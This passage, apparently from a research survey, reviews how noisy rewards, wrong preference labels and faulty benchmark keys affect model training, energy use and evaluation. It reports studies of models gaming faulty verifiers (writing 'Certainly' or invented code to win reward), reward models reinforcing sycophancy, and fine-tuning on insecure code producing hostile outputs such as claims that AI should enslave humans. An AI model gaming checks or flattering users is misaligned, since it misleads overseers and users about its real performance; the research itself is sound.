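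*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved. Which explanation is correct matters less for data quality, because none of the three involves the model learning mathematics from random rewards. In a 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

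### What truly wrong answers do

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the labels that Shao and colleagues had used as incorrect. Of 20 they examined by hand, 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key contained only one, and in other cases the checker had missed that two expressions were equal. They used a language model to list all valid answers, followed by automatic and manual checks, and removed 16.4% of the dataset. This left 12,769 problems with labels that were actually wrong.

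Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10.0 percentage points lower when trained on these labels than when trained on clean ones, depending on the benchmark. It did no better than when it was rewarded for any answer in the required format. When the model had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Training with random numbers as reference answers reduced accuracy to below its level before training.

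With 10% wrong labels, the average loss was about 1.5 points, so "destructive" is a strong word for the effect of low noise. The loss grew steadily to 9.8 points as the share of wrong labels rose to 100%. The losses were hard to repair. At 50% noise, five newer algorithms, including one designed for noisy rewards, remained 3.1% to 7.3% behind ordinary GRPO on clean data. The noise-correcting algorithm failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate, because it assumes that errors are random.

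Zhu and Kang also studied human errors in BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each with a reference query in the database language SQL. They checked 600 of its training examples and had to correct 372, or 62%. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and the corrected versions, and tested them on a separate set that others had corrected. Training on the originals gave accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower, and even the largest models were affected. The number of examples and epochs was the same for both versions, so the loss came from the quality of the references.

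### Errors that average out and errors that recur

Most of this disagreement disappears once random verifier errors are distinguished from errors that repeat on the same example. In the BIRD experiment, each model wrote 16 queries per example in each of ten epochs, or 160 per example in all. If every verdict had an independent 25% chance of being wrong, about 120 of the 160 would still be right, and training would favour correct queries on average. But if an example's reference answer is wrong, the verifier can reject a correct query every time the model writes one.

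Rad and colleagues' theory leads to the same conclusion when applied to each problem separately. In the multiplication example with 398 as the reference, the verifier accepts none of the correct answers and one of the two wrong ones, so J for that problem is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Even if the answer key has a high average J, more training on this problem makes the model worse at it.

This distinction is too simple, because fresh random errors sometimes do lasting harm and some recurring errors do little. Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from independent flips in experiments with a fixed number of epochs, a penalty for moving away from the starting model and no clipping. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built predictable mistakes into a verifier for decimal sums. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned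 to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect verifier.

Wrongly accepted answers did much more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", which few answers contained at first, the model began to write Python-like code with an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier. The error rate before training therefore predicts the damage poorly, because training can make a rare error common.

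Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, separated wrong labels that the model sometimes produces itself, like 398 in the multiplication example, from wrong labels it never produces, like 512. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 maths problems. The table gives its average score on six maths benchmarks, where the untrained model scored 24.8.

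| Share of wrong labels | Labels the model never produces | Labels the model can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

When 90% of labels were wrong, the model still improved considerably if it never produced the wrong answers used as labels, because 80 useful problems remained. If it could produce those answers, training left it worse than before. Yang and colleagues took these labels from the model's current wrong answers, so the harm didn't require the same mistake to recur, only that the label reward some mistake and never the right answer. However, the two kinds of noise gave similar scores when 30% to 70% of labels were wrong, so this distinction doesn't fully explain the effect of noise.

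The 50% row also shows that a model can improve substantially when half its labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the mislabelled problems at first rose as fast as on the others, because skills learned from correct labels carry over, but later lagged behind. This resembles the early peak in image networks trained on random labels, and Yang and colleagues' method makes similar use of it. The method replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer is stable and becoming more common. At 50% noise, this raised the average score by 6.4 to 8.8 points.

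Keeping the examples with the smallest loss, the usual method for images, halved the score to 18.1 when the model could produce the wrong labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a small loss often means only that all the answers in a group received the same reward. The replacement method can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

Preventing some verifier errors adds little training time. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses a small model to recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. A method that used a model more heavily added 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%.

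These conclusions come from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters.

### Disagreement in human preference labels

For many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, no answer key exists. Developers instead show people two replies and ask which is better. A reward model learns to give the preferred reply a higher score, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

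P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

People often disagree about these comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that their training-data labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, found that researchers at the AI company Anthropic agreed with the crowdworkers they had hired only about 63% of the time.

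If every comparison had a true answer and two annotators each erred independently at rate η, they would agree with probability (1 − η)² + η². Agreement of 72.6% would then mean an error rate of about 16%. By the formula for random flips, the effective sample size would be 2 × agreement − 1, or 45%, of the number of labels. But some disagreement reflects real differences in taste, which checking would not remove, and shared biases raise agreement without making the labels better.

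Random errors shrink the differences between scores but don't change their order. Suppose people would prefer reply A to reply B 95% of the time if they made no mistakes. With 16% of labels flipped at random, A wins 0.16 + 0.68 × 0.95 = 81% of comparisons. A reward model that fits these labels scores A 1.4 above B instead of 2.9, but still ranks it first. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adapted the corrected loss for noisy labels to training directly on preferences. Its upper bound on the resulting error grows with 1/(1 − 2η), where η is the fraction of labels flipped, the same factor as in ordinary classification.

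Experiments suggest that the loss can be larger in practice. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) varied the noise in preference data for summaries and dialogue. In the worst cases, raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate by 30 points. Filtering out doubtful pairs recovered part of the lost performance.

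Systematic errors are a greater concern here, as in RLVR, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user's mistaken view over a correct one. A reward model can learn this preference from the labels, and further training can then make flattery more common.

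In recent work, Gupta and Joshi report that preference errors that depended on the features of the options seriously degraded one of the best noise-robust methods in some settings, and that a method with no special protection often did better. Developers also increasingly use language models as judges, and these make systematic errors too. In one medical experiment in the survey, a weak judge credited the model with meeting more criteria as training went on, but the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

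### When the share of bad data is a poor guide

Bad data can also change a model's behavior outside the task it was trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

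Betley and colleagues then kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The model trained on this version did not become hostile. Both datasets contained the same flawed programs in the same proportion, so counting the flaws would not have distinguished them. The researchers suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, since giving someone insecure code without a warning looks malicious unless they asked for it.

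## Measurements of energy use and carbon emissions

Researchers who study data quality usually count examples, epochs or FLOPs, so readers have to estimate the electricity use themselves. Energy researchers measure electricity, but nearly all of them vary the amount of training data rather than its quality.

Researchers usually measure energy use with a program such as CodeCarbon or Carbontracker, which tracks the power drawn by the processors during training and multiplies the energy used by the local electricity supply's emissions per kilowatt-hour. Metering is useful even when the FLOPs are known. In *How to use model architecture and training environment*, del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023) found that an image classifier's FLOPs are a poor guide to its energy use, and that power does not always rise in proportion to GPU utilization, so converting compute into energy is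 safest for one model on one machine.

### Training on less data

In *Data-Centric Green AI*, Verdecchia, Cruz and colleagues (2022) trained six kinds of classifier to recognise spam in 5,574 text messages. Some runs used only a random share of the messages in each class, from 10% upwards. Others used only a share of the 8,169 input columns, nearly all of which record how often a particular word occurs. They repeated each setting 30 times in shuffled order, for about 3,600 runs.

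The largest energy saving, 92.16%, came from training a random forest on fewer messages, which is roughly what one would expect if a tenth of the messages takes a tenth of the energy. The forest's F1 score dropped by less than 0.05 when at least a fifth of the messages remained. Removing columns lowered F1 even less, and at best saved 74.81% of the forest's energy with a 0.06% loss of F1.

The exception was the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a message by looking up the most similar stored messages. Removing columns saved at most 0.92% of its energy, and F1 then fell by 98.05%. Training this classifier is little more than storing the messages, so there was almost no energy to save. The missing words also made it much harder to judge which messages were similar.

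The runs used very little energy. Even the random forest, which used the most, needed a median of only 1.98 joules, enough to power a 10-watt bulb for a fifth of a second. Reducing the data also took energy, about 5% on average, which Verdecchia and colleagues did not count when calculating the savings. They did not introduce any errors, and removing messages at random does not make the remaining labels more likely to be correct. The experiment therefore shows that the collection had more messages and columns than most of the classifiers needed, but it does not measure how wrong labels affect energy use.

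Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026) took similar measurements in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, training larger networks on all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and on a randomly chosen three-quarters of them.

| Network | Energy per epoch, all images | Energy per epoch, three-quarters of images | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.280 kWh | 0.199 kWh | 29% |
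| ResNet-50 | 0.394 kWh | 0.265 kWh | 33% |
| Swin-T | 0.700 kWh | 0.530 kWh | 24% |

Two of the networks saved more than a quarter of their energy, so they also used less energy per image. Reading a smaller dataset from storage may have reduced the time the GPU spent waiting, but Wilson and colleagues did not test this. They took their accuracy figures from other researchers' experiments, in which carefully chosen subsets with about a quarter of the images removed gave the same accuracy as the full set. The energy and accuracy figures therefore come from different runs, none of which varied label quality.

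Wilson and colleagues estimated that researchers trained about 46,000 models from scratch on ImageNet between 2017 and 2025. If each were a ResNet-50 trained for 300 epochs, they would have used 5.46 GWh in total. This estimate excludes unpublished runs. It is close to the 5 GWh that the Apertus team estimated its GPUs used in the single training run of its language model.

Using less energy per epoch helps only if the model still reaches the accuracy the developer wants. *Play it Straight* (Scala, Flesca and Pontieri, 2025) therefore measures the energy that different methods need to reach fixed accuracies. The method it proposes trains briefly on random subsets, then repeatedly adds the examples on which the model is most uncertain or most wrong. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results in watt-hours.

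| Method | Energy to reach 80% | Energy to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 157 | 1,018 |
| GraNd (scores examples first, then trains on a subset) | 924 | 1,232 |
| Active learning with full retraining each round | 711 | 2,421 |
| A new random tenth of the data each epoch | 108 | 197 |
| Play it Straight (margin version) | 63 | 196 |

Choosing examples carefully can use more energy than it saves. GraNd used 838 watt-hours to reach 60% accuracy, while standard training used 20. At 90% accuracy, random subsets did as well as Play it Straight, so selecting informative examples added nothing there. Selection helped more on CIFAR-100, where no version with random subsets reached 75%. Play it Straight reached 75% with 362 to 527 watt-hours, while standard training used 1,837.

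Part of these savings may come from measuring the baseline only partway through a longer learning-rate schedule, a problem Kaddour and colleagues warned about. Scala and colleagues matched the decline in the learning rate to the length of each run, so a shorter standard run might have reached 90% with much less than 1,018 watt-hours.

### Damaging the data and measuring emissions

A 2023 experiment at the Politecnico di Milano comes closest to testing data quality and emissions together. The researchers trained neural networks 1,215 times to classify time series, such as sequences of sensor readings. In some runs they reduced the number of series, and in others they changed labels, deleted values, or added copies of series with contradictory labels. They lowered each measure of quality from 100% to 20% in steps of 10 percentage points and tracked emissions with CodeCarbon.

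Emissions rose steeply with the number of series, while F1 rose slowly. Missing values lowered F1 less than wrong labels or contradictory copies did. The published results on data quality cover only F1, so the experiment doesn't show how quality affects emissions.

The researchers used these results to build a tool that recommends how much data to use. The reported saving of up to 50% comes from the search for good training settings. A developer would normally train N models with different settings on the full dataset and keep the best. With the tool, the developer trains those N models on half the data, then trains n more on a cleaned dataset of the recommended size. If n is very small compared with N, the total number of examples processed approaches half the usual number. In tests of this extreme case, emissions fell by about 40%. With a more realistic 100 first-round and 25 second-round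 runs, they fell by about 15%, because the 25 additional runs on nearly full datasets use about 25% of the energy of the original search on the full dataset.

In one demonstration, the researchers took a dataset of leaf outlines in which 15% of the series were inconsistent and set a target F1 of 0.95. A search of 100 runs on half the data reached 0.91. The tool then removed the inconsistent series and some consistent ones, leaving 68% of the data, and one more run reached 0.961.

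Measured by examples processed, this is equivalent to 100 × 0.5 + 0.68, or about 51 runs on the full dataset, instead of 100. Removing only the inconsistent series would have reduced the 100 runs to the equivalent of 85. Most of the saving therefore came from searching on half the data, which would also have worked on a clean dataset. Cleaning probably contributed more to the accuracy.

Developing the tool emitted 6.7 kg of CO₂ equivalent. The researchers estimate that it would take 274 uses in the realistic scenario to save that much. If each user searched through 1,000 settings instead of 100, 12 uses would be enough.

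### Why a wrong label uses no extra electricity

A neural network trained for ten epochs on 100,000 X-rays uses practically the same electricity whether none of the labels are wrong or 40% are. Training uses the label only in the loss function, which compares it with the prediction. Changing a label from "healthy" to "pneumonia" changes the numbers the computer adds and multiplies, but not how many additions and multiplications it performs. Decision trees are a partial exception, since a tree may grow extra branches to fit mislabelled rows.

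Wrong labels can still raise energy use if developers respond by collecting more data, training for longer or repeating runs. At a noise rate of 10%, the two-class formula for random flips implies that training uses about 1.6 times as much energy if the number of epochs is fixed. Mindermann and colleagues found that training took 22% longer on CIFAR-100, which would use about 22% more electricity on the same machine. Both energy figures are calculated from compute rather than metered.

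Bad data can also make training end sooner. In *Eco-Friendly AI*, Sabella and Vitali (2025) extended the Milan experiment to federated learning, in which many computers each train on their own data and send only the parameters to a central server. They simulated groups of computers in different countries, with missing values and contradictory duplicates in their data, and compared three strategies with training on all the data on every computer.

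| Strategy | Average cut in emissions | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer computers, faulty data kept | 56% | 10% |
| The same computers, faulty data removed | 45% | 8% |
| More computers, faulty data removed | 25% | 12% |

The first two strategies differ only in whether faulty examples were removed. Removing them left less data to process, yet emissions were about a quarter higher, at 55% of the baseline instead of 44%. Sabella and Vitali attribute this to early stopping. The loss on held-out data kept falling with clean data, so training ran for more epochs than with faulty data, where the loss fluctuated and triggered the stop sooner. On the smallest dataset, the third strategy produced more emissions than training on all the data.

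It is unclear whether the extra epochs improved accuracy. The results for the individual datasets suggest that cleaning slightly improved accuracy on the same computers, but the overall averages show slightly lower accuracy with cleaning. Much of the 56% saving came from the choice of computers and had little to do with data. The system gave emissions a weight of 70% when it ranked the computers, so it favoured efficient machines in places with low-carbon electricity.

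Sabella and Vitali ran a further 90 simulations with damaged labels, blanks or contradictory copies. They recorded how much energy these runs used, but their paper discusses only the effect on accuracy. No published study appears to have measured how much electricity a model needs to reach the same accuracy with clean labels and with wrong ones, or to have included the electricity used for cleaning in such a comparison.

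### The energy cost of curation

Curation saves energy overall only if developers use the improved dataset often enough:

runs needed to break even = energy used for curation / energy saved per run

In an example from Wilson and colleagues, selecting the best three-quarters of ImageNet takes as much energy as one full training run. Each later run then uses 24% to 33% less energy. They put the break-even point at three to four runs, although at a 24% saving it is slightly later, at 4.2 runs (1/0.24). A team that trains only one model would therefore use more energy on the selection than it saved, but if thousands of teams used the reduced dataset, their combined savings would exceed that energy almost at once. Wilson and colleagues calculate that a reduced ImageNet, shared from the start, could have saved 1.4 to 1.9 GWh.

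The same formula gives a rough estimate of when correcting labels is worthwhile. Suppose a team has 50,000 small photographs, 10% of them randomly mislabeled, and each training run uses 1 kWh, about what Scala and colleagues needed to reach 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the errors lengthen training by 22%, as in the CIFAR-100 experiment, correcting them saves 18% of the energy used in each run, or 0.18 kWh.

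A person who spends five seconds on each photograph at a 50-watt computer would work for 69 hours and use about 3.5 kWh, which would take 19 training runs to recover. Training ten networks to find suspicious labels, each on nine-tenths of the data, would use 9 kWh and take 50 runs to recover, not counting the energy used to correct the labels. On these assumptions, a team that trains only a few models would not save energy by correcting its labels, so its reason for doing so would be accuracy.

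A team can instead filter out suspected errors during training, but this adds computation to every run. *Step-E* (2025) describes one such method, which lengthened each epoch by 38.4%, from 13.85 to 19.17 seconds. On photographs with real human labelling errors, it raised accuracy from 43.3% to 50.4%. A network trained on the correct labels reached 60.5%, so the filter recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. If energy use rises in line with running time, the filter also increased the energy used per epoch by over a third.

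Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, counted the compute needed to select examples for fine-tuning language models. They trained over 600 models on up to about 100 million tokens. The last two columns below compare the compute they counted for selection with that of one training pass over 100 million tokens.

| Selection method | Compute (FLOPs) | Share of one pass, 7-billion-parameter model | Share of one pass, 70-billion-parameter model |
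|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 10⁸ | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Comparing meanings with a small model | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Measuring a 7-billion-parameter model's loss on each text | 1.53 × 10¹⁸ | 33% | 3% |
| Calculating how each text would change that model | 8.27 × 10¹⁸ | 176% | 16% |

The last method chose the best examples when Yin and Rush ignored the compute used for selection. But with the smaller model, selection takes more compute than training on all the data once, so it can't save compute in a single one-pass run. With the larger model, the method uses no more compute than training on all the data if a subset of up to 84% works as well as the whole. Sharing the selection among several tasks also helps, but with the 7-billion-parameter model the method needed 20 tasks to beat the most efficient alternatives.

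Few developers of selection methods check this balance. Wilson and colleagues looked at ten papers on choosing data subsets for deep learning. Three gave energy efficiency as a motive, but only one of the ten measured energy use.

Curation seems to account for a growing share of the emissions from language models, though the evidence comes from only two models, whose emissions were counted differently. For BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.3 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent for data processing, tokenisation and benchmarking, or 5% of the total. For Olmo 3, curation caused slightly more emissions than the final training runs. Downloading the raw text emits little by comparison. Common Crawl and a partner company estimate that collecting five billion web pages emitted about 326 kg, equivalent to about six of the ResNet-50 runs on ImageNet at the global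 average carbon intensity of electricity.

### Savings from other choices

Developers can often save more energy by changing the model or the machine. Del Rey and colleagues compared image classifiers trained on two kinds of local computer and in the cloud. Choosing a suitable model and machine reduced energy use by up to 80.72% with little loss of accuracy. Choosing the model alone saved up to 65%, with a loss of no more than 2% in F1. *Uncovering energy efficient practices in deep learning training* (2023) reports that a simpler network can halve training energy.

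These are the largest savings in each comparison, so a developer who already uses an efficient network on suitable hardware has less to gain. They can be combined with savings from data. If a better model saves 65% of the energy and removing redundant images saves 29% of the rest, the run uses about 25% of the original energy (0.35 × 0.71).

The location of a run can change its emissions but not the energy it uses. Wilson and colleagues put the carbon intensity of electricity at 21 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour in Lesotho and 1,310 in Turkmenistan. The same run would therefore emit about 62 times as much in Turkmenistan, a far larger difference than any of the metered changes to a dataset produced.

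The comparison is a limited guide to priorities. Switching to a smaller network or cleaner electricity does not correct the labels for faint pneumonias that annotators have always missed. Savings of any kind may also shrink if developers respond by doing more runs, a rebound effect that both Wilson and Verdecchia and their colleagues discuss.

### Loss spikes and restarts in large runs

Large training runs sometimes have loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss. Developers may then return to a checkpoint, an earlier saved copy of the model, and discard the training done since. If bad data caused the spike, the compute used for that training would be a direct form of waste.

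Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion parameters, had about 20 spikes in its training loss. Each time, the developers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not return. When they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, no spike occurred either. They concluded that the spikes came from a combination of particular batches with a particular state of the model, and not from bad data as such.

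PaLM's 20 restarts probably wasted little compute. Training ran for about 255,000 steps, so if each restart discarded between 100 and 500 steps, together they discarded between 0.8% and 4% of the run.

Meta's OPT-175B, also from 2022, needed at least 35 manual restarts in two months, which its developers linked to hardware failures. When the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Meta's later training run for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, and the developers attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

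OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, provides better evidence that data can contribute to spikes during training. Its developers found that the batches where spikes occurred often contained the same few characters or words repeated many times in a row. Removing documents with 32 or more consecutive repetitions reduced the spikes but did not eliminate them. The developers also changed the model's design and starting parameters to make training more stable. Among later open models, DeepSeek-V3's developers reported no irrecoverable spikes, and Kimi K2's reported no spikes at all, which they credited to a change in the training algorithm. Large training runs on web text can therefore be stable without perfect data. None of these developers appears to have published the share of restarts caused by faulty data.

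More compute can be wasted in the experiments before the final training run than in the run itself. Verdecchia and colleagues cite an estimate by Strubell and colleagues that the electricity for training one language model cost about $5, while the electricity for all the research behind it cost $9,870. Recent ratios are much lower. Denain and Wu estimate for Epoch AI that three companies spent between 3.4 and 9.4 times as much on their other research compute as on their final runs.

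If bad data made developers repeat just 5% of that other work, the waste would equal 17% to 47% of the compute spending on the final runs, far more than PaLM's restarts took. The 5% is only an illustration, since no developer has published how many runs it repeated because of bad data or metered the electricity those runs used.

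## Audits of label errors in test sets

Developers compare experimental runs by their test scores, so wrong labels in a test set can make them keep the wrong model. Checking 50,000 pictures by hand takes a long time, so most auditors first use a model to pick out suspicious labels.

### How confident learning works

The method in *Confident Learning* (2019) uses a model's predicted probabilities to estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones they probably are.

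1. Split the X-rays into parts. For each part, train a model on the other parts and record the probability it gives to each label. No prediction then comes from a model that has memorised the label in question.
2. Set a threshold for each class. For pneumonia, this is the average predicted probability of pneumonia among the X-rays with that label, say 0.7. Separate thresholds allow for models that are less sure of some classes than of others.
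3. Count the "healthy" X-rays whose probability of pneumonia reaches 0.7, and count the opposite cases in the same way. If an X-ray passes both thresholds, the more probable class counts.
4. Rescale the counts to fit the number of X-rays with each label. If the result is 30 "healthy" labels that should be "pneumonia" and 10 the other way round, the estimated noise rate η is 4%.
5. For every X-ray, subtract the highest probability of any other label from the probability of the given label. Flag the 40 X-rays with the lowest results.
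6. Ask people to check the flagged X-rays.

The estimate assumes that errors depend only on the true class. If annotators always miss faint pneumonias, the models in step 1 learn to classify them as healthy, and the method flags none of them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors the method flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those people recognised.

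### Ten well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten datasets of images, text and sound. They showed each flagged example they checked to five Mechanical Turk workers, who chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. They counted the given label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

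On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors, so the average error rate is at least 3.3%. The rates ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches from which the workers checked a sample of 2,500. In ImageNet, they confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or 5.8%. Only 1,428 of these had a clear replacement label. For the rest, the original and proposed labels both applied, neither applied, or no majority of workers agreed.

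Experts then reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, spending about a minute on each instead of the workers' five seconds. They found errors in 16% of the unflagged images, so Northcutt and colleagues estimated that ImageNet's true error rate was closer to 20%. But in more than half of the unflagged images counted as errors, both labels applied. Excluding such cases, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of ImageNet labels are wrong.

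### When wrong labels change a ranking

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A perfect model scores 95%. A weaker model answers 930 of the other 950 questions correctly and has learned to give the key's wrong answer on 40 of the 50, so it scores 97% and ranks first even though it is wrong on at least 60 questions.

In general,

score = a × (1 − η) + m × η

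where a is the model's accuracy on questions with a correct key and m is the share of wrong keys that it reproduces. At η = 0.05, if one model's m is 0.8 higher than another's, the wrong keys can cancel a true lead of up to 4.2 percentage points. If neither model reproduces any wrong key, those questions add nothing to either score and the ranking stays the same. The developer then needs only a slightly longer test, about 5% longer in this case, to make up for the lost questions.

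Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet and 13 on CIFAR-10. Correcting or removing the known errors left the rankings on the full test sets largely unchanged. The ImageNet ranking changed drastically when they scored the models only on mislabelled images that had a clear correct label. NASNet, a large network, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first.

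To study the levels in between, the researchers removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of wrongly labelled ones. In ImageNet, this share started at 2.9%. When it reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, although larger networks still scored higher on the original labels. On CIFAR-10, the small VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 after a rise of 5 percentage points.

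Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn more of the annotators' systematic mistakes. That is plausible, but part of the reversal follows from the choice of images, each of which has an original label and a different corrected one. A model can match only one of the two, so every original label it matches lowers its best possible score on the corrected labels. The replacement labels also came from a ResNet-50's suggestions, which may favour similar networks. Because the researchers changed only the test set, their results don't show that small networks do better when the training labels are noisier.

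### Higher error rates in harder tests

Some general-knowledge tests for language models have about the same error rate as the workers found in ImageNet. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate by Gema and colleagues that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, enough to affect model rankings in the subjects with the most errors. The model's developers also removed 5.3% of the 69,168 items in the 15 Arabic test sets they used. Translated tests were especially prone to errors, because translation can change the correct answer.

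Audits of harder tests have found much higher error rates. Several covered Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The research organisation FutureHouse checked its biology and chemistry answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam, and Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, audited its physics questions and five other physics tests.

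In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audits tests in which a model changes real software and automatic checks decide whether the change works. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) covers MedCalc, a test of medical calculations.

| Test and auditor | Items checked | Judges | Items found faulty |
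|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry (FutureHouse) | Answers in both subjects | People and AI | About 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects (Zhai and colleagues) | All 2,500 | Outside and in-house experts, with AI checks | 46% revised, 28% left as uncertain |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics (Ansari and colleagues) | The 98 of 202 on which GPT-5.6-Sol failed every attempt | Physicists | 86, or 43% of the 202 |
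| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | The 138 of 500 that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently | At least six engineers per task | 82, or 16% of the 500 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (OpenAI) | The 286 of 731 that an automatic filter flagged | Five engineers per task | 249, or 34% of the 731 |
| MedCalc | All 1,047 | AI, with physicians reviewing 7 cases | 279, or 27% |

The rates aren't directly comparable. For example, Zhai and colleagues also looked for faults in the worked solutions, which don't affect a model's score. Their revisions raised the scores of eight models by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

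The way developers build hard tests probably explains part of their higher error rate compared with ordinary tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) admitted a question only if leading models failed it. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 5% of them with wrong answers, and the models can solve 80% of the valid ones. The filter removes 760 valid questions and keeps the other 190, along with practically all 50 faulty ones, so the share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 21%. The exam's reviewers could have removed many faulty questions, but according to The Decoder, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

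### Model failures that are label failures

The same arithmetic applies to any strong model. If it misses every question with a wrong key and a share e of the others, then

share of its failures due to wrong keys = η / (η + (1 − η) × e)

If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong and a model is marked wrong on all of those items, the wrong keys account for 15% of its marked errors when its true error rate is 30%, 51% when it is 5%, and 84% when it is 1%. A test that is adequate for weak models can therefore be nearly useless for finding out what strong models can't do.

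Ansari and colleagues attributed only 19 of 308 apparent failures in physics to the model. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers and 95 to graders that rejected a correct answer. One question required the energy of a magnetic system without specifying a convention, and two common conventions give values that differ by a factor of four.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with internet access, solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the specialists rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model had been right in every such case. Chandra and colleagues don't report how many cases there were, so the error rate is unknown. They also found two questions that did not fully specify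 a convention. A specialist's answer could still be wrong if the model made the same error, but this is unlikely because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess.

In coding benchmarks, a wrong label is usually a check that requires something the task description doesn't specify. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the checks import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so many valid fixes fail. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, it recalled a parameter that the checks required from the software's release notes. Like the weaker model in the example above, it could gain points by already knowing what the checks expected.

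Checks can also be too weak to catch bad solutions. In two reviews, OpenAI judged only 66% to 73% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be sound, yet the best models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed some faulty tasks. METR (2026), an independent AI evaluator, asked four software maintainers to review changes that had passed the checks in SWE-bench Verified, and reports that the maintainers would not have merged many of them. Maintainers may reject a change for other reasons, however, so not every rejection indicates a label error.

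### Choosing between models

Correcting the six physics tests changed the ranking of the three main models on two of them. On one, PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from last place (26.5%) to first (90.2%), but it led Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 0.3 points. The procedure also favoured GPT-5.6-Sol, because on both tests the physicists checked only questions it had failed and then dropped the faulty ones, including any on which a rival had matched the answer key. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the ranking stayed the same, but the gap between first and third place grew from 6 to 14 points.

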